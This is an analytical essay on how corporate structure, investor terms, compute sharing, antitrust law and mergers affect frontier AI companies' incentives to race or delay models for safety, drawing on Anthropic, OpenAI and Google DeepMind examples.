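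Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such documents, so competition for recruits doesn't fully explain their adoption. Rivals have been much less likely to copy practices that would make them fall behind in the race. None adopted a lasting version of Anthropic's pledge to stop training at a fixed threshold, and Anthropic has since dropped it. Publishing a policy can help a company attract recruits, but recruiting gains will probably never be large enough to make up for falling far behind.

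Mowshowitz also worries that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices partly to fit in, so the companies they turn down get a false idea of what matters to recruits.

The mechanism also needs at least one company that careful researchers want to join. Ma reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI publicly resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Someone who thinks every frontier developer is reckless can only leave the field, which leaves the companies with fewer employees who hold that view.

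### Keeping investors out of safety decisions

A company can adopt a legal form that lets its directors put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the shares. The shares still sold above the planned price range, so any discount was too small to prevent a successful offering.

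Public benefit corporation status protects directors who delay a model but doesn't oblige them to delay one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

Anthropic has gone further by separating ownership from control. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, so outside investors can't replace the board for delaying a model.

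Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, but Mowshowitz argues that it looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. He also points out that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. If the trustees wanted to stop a dangerous training run, they might have to persuade people whose wealth depended on continuing it.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full legal control of the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Safety wasn't the only issue in the dispute, but the board lost because its staff could leave together for a company with plenty of money and chips.

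OpenAI's nonprofit foundation still appoints the board of the for-profit company. In its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". The agreement is stronger than a duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, but directors who believe that OpenAI must lead the field to fulfil its mission could still use it to justify hurrying.

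These structures don't provide the money to buy chips. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's business depends on recursive self-improvement, that it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement, and that it won't slow the frontier on its own. Even directors who are free of their shareholders can still race because they distrust other companies.

### Making delay cheaper

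Investors could agree in advance to tolerate delays made for safety. If a fund promises a company another $10 billion for releasing a new model by June 30, the contract could extend the deadline by one day for every day that an outside evaluator certifies as necessary for safety. Without the evaluator, a company that was late for other reasons could call the delay a safety measure. The leading companies could probably get such terms, but a company in fourth place has less power to bargain and more reason to hurry.

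Companies could also be required to disclose which models they held back for safety, for how long, and because of what danger. Investors might then be able to tell a careful company from one whose engineers had failed. But disclosure doesn't ensure that investors will care. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. Anthropic also warned that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Investors still bought the shares at a higher price than planned. A report of a delay would at least give them something specific to judge, though it could also show rivals how close the company was to a new capability.

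Sharing computing power would reduce the amount each company has to raise. Rivals already rent it to each other. Rijo reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google's cloud business about $121 billion, and The State of AI cites reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month through 2029. The SpaceX payments would total $3.75 billion a quarter, or 22% of Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue.

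These deals are ordinary purchases, so Anthropic still needs to raise money. A shared public pool of computing might remove that need, but cheaper computing would also let every company train larger models. The pool would do more to reduce racing if companies could use it only for safety research and outside testing, and inspectors checked what they ran. A company could then keep its safety team supplied with chips even when investors wanted all of its own chips used for the next model.

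### Why companies can't agree to stop hiring

The companies could end the contest for staff most directly by agreeing not to recruit from each other. But American antitrust law, which protects competition for workers as well as for customers, forbids such agreements because they keep pay down. The Justice Department treats them as illegal per se unless they are reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project, and since 2016 it has warned that it may bring criminal charges.

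In the 2000s, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm agreed, mostly in pairs, not to approach each other's employees about jobs. In 2007 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, complained to Eric Schmidt, his counterpart at Google, that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer, and Google fired the recruiter.

The Justice Department brought civil cases in 2010, and the companies settled without paying a fine. About 64,000 engineers and other technical staff then sued as a class. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm paid $20 million. The judge rejected the other four companies' first offer, $324.5 million, as too low, and in 2015 approved a settlement of $415 million. The total of $435 million came to about $6,800 per employee before legal fees, and was about a seventh of the roughly $3 billion in pay that the employees' expert estimated they had lost.

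AI companies would have trouble defending such an agreement as a safety measure, since it would save them a great deal of money whether or not it made anyone safer. It would also damage the race to the top, because researchers could no longer easily leave a careless company for a careful one.

Companies that lent staff to a joint safety laboratory could probably lawfully agree not to recruit each other's people from it for a short period, as long as the laboratory could not work well without that rule. A single company can also make its own employees wait before joining a competitor, where the law allows it. Google DeepMind has reportedly used paid non-compete agreements of up to a year for some staff in Britain. After a year, much of what they know about current models would be out of date. But California, where most American frontier developers are based, doesn't enforce such agreements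 against employees.

### What a merger would do

A merger would let managers set one pay scale and move researchers from capabilities to safety without losing them to a domestic rival. Separate companies can't lawfully agree to do this, but antitrust law would treat the merged organization as a single employer. Researchers could still go abroad or, unless a licensing law prevented it, start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did.

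Trusts, patient contracts and disclosure rules don't stop investors from moving their money to a faster domestic developer, so a delay by one company can cost its shareholders much more than the lost sales. A merger would remove that option, but the merged organization would have to pay for the companies' existing commitments, and Anthropic's alone average $45 billion a year.
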